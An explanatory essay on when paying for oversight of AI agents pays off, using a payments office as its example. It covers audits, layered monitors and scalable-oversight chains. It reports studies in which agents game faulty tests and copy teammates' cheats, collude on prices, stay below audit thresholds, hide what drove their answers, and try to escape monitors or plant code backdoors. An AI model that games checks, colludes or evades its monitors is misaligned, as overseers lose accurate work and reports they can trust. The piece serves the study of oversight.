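Calling the supplier would expose the forged invoice, but a call takes several minutes and the payments office makes hundreds of payments a day. The company has to decide which posts deserve careful checking. An overseer is worth having at a given post if

*vaH* > *K* + *D* + *B* + *N*.

On the left, *v* is the number of violations the agent commits per day, *a* is the share that the overseer stops and nobody else would have stopped, and *H* is the average harm from one violation. On the right are the overseer's daily costs. *K* is the cost of employing or running the overseer, *D* is the cost of delay, *B* is the value lost when it blocks good work, and *N* is any new harm it introduces, such as the risk that a thief steals its password.

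### The payments office, post by post

Suppose 1% of decisions at every level are violations. The coordinator's violations do the most harm, because twelve other agents may act on them. Each overseer is a monitor model that stops 80% of violations and wrongly blocks 5% of permitted decisions. A wrongly blocked decision costs $10 at a worker's post, $20 at a lead's and $100 at the coordinator's, where more agents have to wait. At each post, running the monitor costs $10 a day, delay costs $5 and new harm costs $5.

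| | Coordinator | Each lead | Each worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decisions per day | 10 | 40 | 100 |
| Violations per day | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |
| Harm per violation | $5,000 | $500 | $50 |
| Harm prevented per day | $400 | $160 | $40 |
| Running cost, delay and new harm | $20 | $20 | $20 |
| Good work blocked | $50 | $40 | $50 |
| Net gain per day | $330 | $100 | −$30 |

Pairing all thirteen agents with overseers gains the company $360 a day, while overseeing only the coordinator and the three leads gains it $630. The other nine overseers therefore lose the company $270 a day together, but a company that checked only whether pairing was profitable overall would keep them.

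Which agents should have an overseer depends on how much the overseer costs and how often it raises false alarms. If each overseer is a person who costs $200 a day instead of $10, only the coordinator's is worth having. If the monitor's false alarm rate falls from 5% to the 0.4% that Anthropic measured for auto mode, a monitor is worth having for every agent. A worker's monitor breaks even at about two false alarms a day.

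Rank matters here only because I assumed that harm rises with it. A worker who sends money abroad, where the company can't recover it, may need an overseer more than his team lead does. An overseer's value also depends on what the other overseers catch. If the leads' overseers would stop half of the coordinator's bad orders, the coordinator's own overseer prevents $200 of harm a day instead of $400, though she is still worth her cost.

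*Superintelligent Software Engineering* (2026) applies similar reasoning to people's time. It recommends that humans have the final say on decisions, which are rare, and leave the many individual changes to mechanical checks. Lim's plan to keep political officers out of smaller units follows the same logic.

### Auditing the workers at random

The nine workers don't have to go unchecked. Suppose a worker gains *g* from a violation, the company catches him with probability *q*, and he then loses *P*, which includes giving back the gain. The violation earns him *g* − *qP* on average, so he has no reason to commit it if

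*qP* ≥ *g*.

For example, a worker could make $500 by paying a friend's company for work it never did. If he would lose a job worth $10,000 to him if caught, a 5% chance of detection is enough to deter him. Auditors who recognise 80% of the violations they examine would have to audit 6.25% of payments, or about 56 of the 900 that the nine workers make each day.

Audits can't deter mistakes, because a worker who mistypes an account number isn't weighing gains against penalties. If 60% of the workers' violations are deliberate, audits prevent about $30 of harm per worker a day. They cost about $4, since auditors check few payments and don't delay any. A dedicated overseer would prevent $46 of harm by deterring the same deliberate violations and stopping most of the mistakes, but would cost $70.

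The deterrence condition has a limit, because *q* can't exceed 1. If the worker could steal $50,000 and had only $10,000 to lose, auditing every payment afterwards wouldn't deter him. The company would have to stop the payment before it went out or reduce the amount he could send.

Audits are also a poor safeguard against irreversible harm. Suppose the coordinator has a one-in-10,000 chance each day of giving an order that would destroy the company's $10 million of reserves. An overseer that stops 80% of such orders before they take effect prevents $800 of expected harm a day. An audit the following week prevents none of it, unless the prospect of the audit deters the coordinator from giving the order.

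### Penalties for agents without wages

A penalty can affect an AI agent only through its training or its instructions. The evidence on instructions is mixed. *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026) cites research in which language models changed their choices in response to contracts and to what others could observe. But Cahyono's penalties often failed to end collusion, and fines had little effect in a pricing experiment in *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* (2026).

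That experiment used two copies of a small DeepSeek model as competing sellers. It measured collusion on a scale where 0 is the profit of competing firms and 1 is the profit of a monopoly. The sellers scored 0.44 without fines and 0.39 when a third copy, the "Warden", could fine them, a difference well within the margin of error. The fines took only a few per cent of profits, so they may have been too small to meet the deterrence condition. Even so, a company can't assume that a fine written into an agent's instructions will work as it would on a person.

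In the deterrence condition, a 2% chance of losing $5,000 is equivalent to a 20% chance of losing $500. *Rent-Seeking Language Models* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested more directly whether this equivalence holds, by training small language models. The models learnt to get high scores from a *reward model*, which rates answers but can give undeserved credit, for instance for confident details about things that don't exist. An audit replaced the reward model's score with a more accurate one and penalised the language model for exploiting the difference.

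Frequent mild audits worked better than rare severe ones when the expected fine was held constant. Each tenfold increase in the audit rate raised the share of comparisons that the trained model won by about four percentage points, while rare severe audits were barely better than none. Part of this advantage may not come from deterrence, because more audits also gave the model more accurate scores to learn from, which would have improved its answers even without fines. Either explanation favours frequent mild audits for developers.

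Wang and colleagues also compared random audits with audits of answers that looked suspicious, and found the two about equally effective per audit. They saw an early sign that models learnt to stay just below the threshold that triggered a targeted audit. Random audits avoid this problem because they have no threshold.

Letting agents influence which of their actions get checked is riskier still. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*, asked models to report how much each part of a question had influenced their answer. A checker could test only some of these claims, by changing one part of the question and seeing whether the answer changed. Because the tests were noisy, even an honest claim could lose points. So if the checker concentrated on the parts a model called important, the model did best by calling nothing important.

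When some checks were reserved for parts chosen regardless of the report, hiding everything no longer had an advantage. Five commercial models switched almost perfectly between hiding and honesty as the audit rule changed, but Zhang and colleagues had spelled out the payoffs for them. The experiment shows that models can follow such incentives, though they may not notice them unaided. If auditors in the payments office examined only the payments that workers marked as unusual, the workers would have a reason to stop marking them.

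### How many layers of overseers to add

The break-even rule also limits how far the company should go in overseeing its overseers. The coordinator's violations would do $500 of harm a day if nobody stopped them. The first overseer stops $400 of that, which leaves $100. A second overseer with the same skill and independent errors would stop another $80 and cost about $70, so she is barely worth having. A third would stop only $16, which is less than she would cost.

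If the first two overseers tend to miss the same violations, with a correlation of 0.5, the second prevents only $40 of harm and isn't worth her cost either. A second overseer for the leads isn't worth the cost even if the overseers' errors are independent. So the company can stop adding overseers long before it finds a perfect one, once the remaining harm is smaller than the cost of another layer.

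That calculation assumes each overseer does her best. If overseers slack off, control may weaken from one level to the next. Economists call this *loss of control*, and some thought it limited how large a firm could grow. Calvo and Wellisz (1978), in *Supervision, Loss of Control, and the Optimum Size of the Firm*, found that this limit depends on whether employees know when someone is watching them.

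Suppose a supervisor can watch each subordinate for a third of the time, and people work only while they can see someone watching. A supervisor whose own boss watches her for a third of the time then does her job for only a third of the time, so each of her workers is watched for a ninth of the time. One level further down, it is a twenty-seventh. But if nobody can tell when someone is watching, and the penalty for slacking is large enough, everyone works all the time, and control is as strong at the bottom of the hierarchy as at the top.

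Calvo and Wellisz concluded that the height of the hierarchy doesn't limit the firm's size if employees can't tell when they are being monitored, but that loss of control may limit it if they can. This is a good reason to recheck overseers' verdicts at random instead of adding a full second layer of oversight.

Calvo and Wellisz are more optimistic about oversight than Strulovici, whose monitors can take bribes to stay silent. Unpredictable checks keep a lazy supervisor working, but they don't help if she can bribe the person who checks her.

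Monitor models are less likely to slack off, but some are bad at detecting violations. *Why LLM Agents Collapse Without Oversight* (2026) points out that even if a company acts on every violation its auditor detects, harm can't fall below the share that the auditor misses. In its tests of ten open-weight models, the strongest planner was the worst auditor. Choosing the most capable agent to oversee the others could therefore be a mistake.

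### When the agent is more capable than its overseer

AI developers face a harder version of the regress, because a new model may be more capable than any model they already trust. One proposal is a chain in which a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, and if the stronger one passes, it is trusted to check the next. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to calculate how often this would work.

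They started with single links, using four games in which a "Guard" tries to stop a "Houdini" from escaping its oversight:

- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify a hidden killer among them.
- In Debate, a judge decides which of two debaters is right.
- In Backdoor Code, a reviewer looks for a malicious function hidden in a program.
- In Wargames, a monitor tries to stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company.

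Engels and colleagues gave each model separate Elo ratings as a Guard and as a Houdini. In Elo, the rating system used in chess, a player rated 400 points above an opponent should win about ten games in eleven. They then related these ratings to the models' general ability, measured by their ratings on Chatbot Arena, where people compare models' answers.

In Debate, models with greater general ability made better judges but no more successful debaters. In Backdoor Code, general ability helped the Houdini more than the Guard, but mainly because stronger models more often wrote backdoors that worked, and those backdoors were no harder to detect.

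Engels and colleagues used these trends to estimate how often a chain with the best number of links would succeed if the final model were 400 points more capable than the first overseer.

| Game | Estimated success |
|---|---|
| Debate | 51.7% |
| Mafia | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% |
| Wargames | 9.4% |

Oversight generally succeeds less often as the gap grows. The figure for Debate is less encouraging than it looks, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time.

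The chain succeeds only if every link holds, and each added link is another that can fail. But adding links also narrows the capability gap each overseer faces. Suppose the final model is 800 points more capable than the first overseer, and the game favours overseers by 400 points when the two sides are equally capable. If ability helps both sides equally, Engels and colleagues' formula gives a 9% chance of success with one link, 25% with two, 33% with four and 27% with eight. If the game favours neither side, the chance is about 1% with one link and slightly lower with two.

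More links therefore help only if catching a violation is easier than hiding one, which a company can sometimes arrange. For example, even a weak overseer can easily compare the account number on an invoice with the one in the original contract, however clever the agent that forged the invoice.

The percentages themselves deserve little weight because the games were simple and the Houdinis were older models following instructions to deceive. Engels and colleagues also measured only single links, then calculated results for multiple links by assuming that failures at different links are independent.

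### Cheating that survives rejection

The break-even rule treats violations as separate events, but agents that share their work can also copy each other's violations. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied this in 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents. ("Preregistered" means that Vaid fixed the design and analysis of each experiment before running it.)

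The agents had to write programs, but one of the tests for each program was faulty, so no correct solution could pass it. Agents were instructed not to tailor their code to the tests and to report any task they couldn't complete. When GPT-5.6 Luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated by making the faulty test pass. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' code. Among those that saw the system had accepted a teammate's cheat, 94% cheated.

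In the experiment closest to pairing, an AI reviewer read each submission and decided whether to accept it. It rejected 171 of 172 cheats, missing a smaller share than almost any overseer described so far. Another agent then saw each cheat in the record, nearly always labeled as rejected. Of these 172 agents, 59 (34%) still cheated, about five times the rate among agents working alone.

Correcting a mistake later also had a limited effect. When the record showed an accepted cheat, 96% of agents copied it. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheat reduced this to 68%.

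Agents may have copied the cheats partly because they took the cheats being accepted as permission. One sentence explaining that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests led 30 of 68 agents working alone to cheat, though they had seen no cheating. A rejected cheat doesn't imply permission, but it still shows a method that makes the test pass, which may explain why so many agents copied it.

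Warnings from honest teammates worked better, if they came early. In one experiment, a single cheater led 61 of 80 agents to cheat. One warning about the faulty test cut the number to 12, and two warnings cut it to 2. Once the system had accepted the cheat, however, 82% of agents still cheated after a warning.

Vaid also put agents in networks of 256, where each could see the work of six neighbours. Each network included one planted agent that cheated persistently. The share of agents cheating on the first problem rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds. Warnings from planted honest agents held it at 12%. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

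The value of oversight also depends on the model. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see a cheat that had been accepted. The experiments may also overstate how readily agents copy violations in ordinary work, because no honest solution could pass in the experiments, while agents doing ordinary work can usually succeed without breaking a rule.

Still, the results expose a weakness in overseers that act on one agent at a time. Suppose a worker in the payments office splits a $12,000 payment into three to avoid the daily limit. His overseer blocks it, but the attempt stays in a log that the other eight workers read, and they may learn from it how to commit the next violation.

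This can change whether an overseer is worth her cost. If each visible violation leads to an average of half another violation, and each copy does the same, one violation eventually becomes two. An overseer who blocks a worker's violations and keeps the attempts out of sight then prevents $80 of harm a day, more than the $70 she costs. If others copy the blocked attempts just as often, she prevents only the original $40.

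An overseer who finds a violation should immediately warn the other overseers and agents about the rule, without circulating a usable copy of the violation. Vaid recommends sending warnings before the system accepts any work, and accepting code only after it passes hidden tests. Vaid didn't test whether deleting rejected cheats from the record would stop them from spreading, so this remains unclear.

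### How people and models react to close checking

Checking an agent may also change how it behaves when it isn't breaking any rule. In *The Hidden Costs of Control*, Falk and Kosfeld (2006) ran an experiment in which a principal could impose a minimum level of performance or leave the agent free to choose. Most agents did less for a principal who imposed the minimum. Most of those who reacted badly said they took the minimum as a sign of distrust.

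The principal's earnings did not rise or fall steadily with the minimum. A low minimum may lose more in goodwill than it gains in effort, while a high one may secure enough effort to make up for the loss. *The Hidden Costs of Control*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications, lists one follow-up, a 2012 study by Ziegelmeyer and colleagues, with a mixed outcome. They wrote that they "largely confirm the existence of hidden costs of control", so the reaction seems to be real, but how much it matters is less certain.

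Pairing a worker with an overseer could provoke a similar reaction, though an overseer isn't the same as a minimum requirement. A worker who used to query odd invoices on his own initiative may stop once the company gives him a full-time overseer. If those queries saved $20 a day, the company should add $20 to *N*, the new harm in the break-even rule. Random audits that apply to everyone might seem less like a personal accusation, though the experiment didn't test that.

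There is little comparable evidence for AI agents, and it deals more with the effects of telling them they are monitored than with lost goodwill. Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026), in *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, ran 100 debates among GPT-5.2 agents and varied what the agents believed about observers. The agents' vocabulary became about 25% more varied during a debate when they believed people were evaluating them, 22% when they believed an AI system was, and 18% when they believed people were watching but not evaluating them. These changes in style don't show whether the agents worked harder or followed more rules.

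In the pricing experiment with the Warden, telling the sellers that someone would monitor their behaviour lowered their collusion score from 0.44 to 0.28, but the margins of error overlap. Telling them that someone would monitor their thoughts left it at 0.44. When the prompt also hinted at collusion, the warning about their thoughts led to significantly more collusion. *Collusion Risks Among AI Reasoning Agents Justify Certification Requirements* used a small model for these tests, and larger ones may react differently. Until someone tests that, a company should value a monitor model by the violations it blocks and assume that announcing it prevents none.
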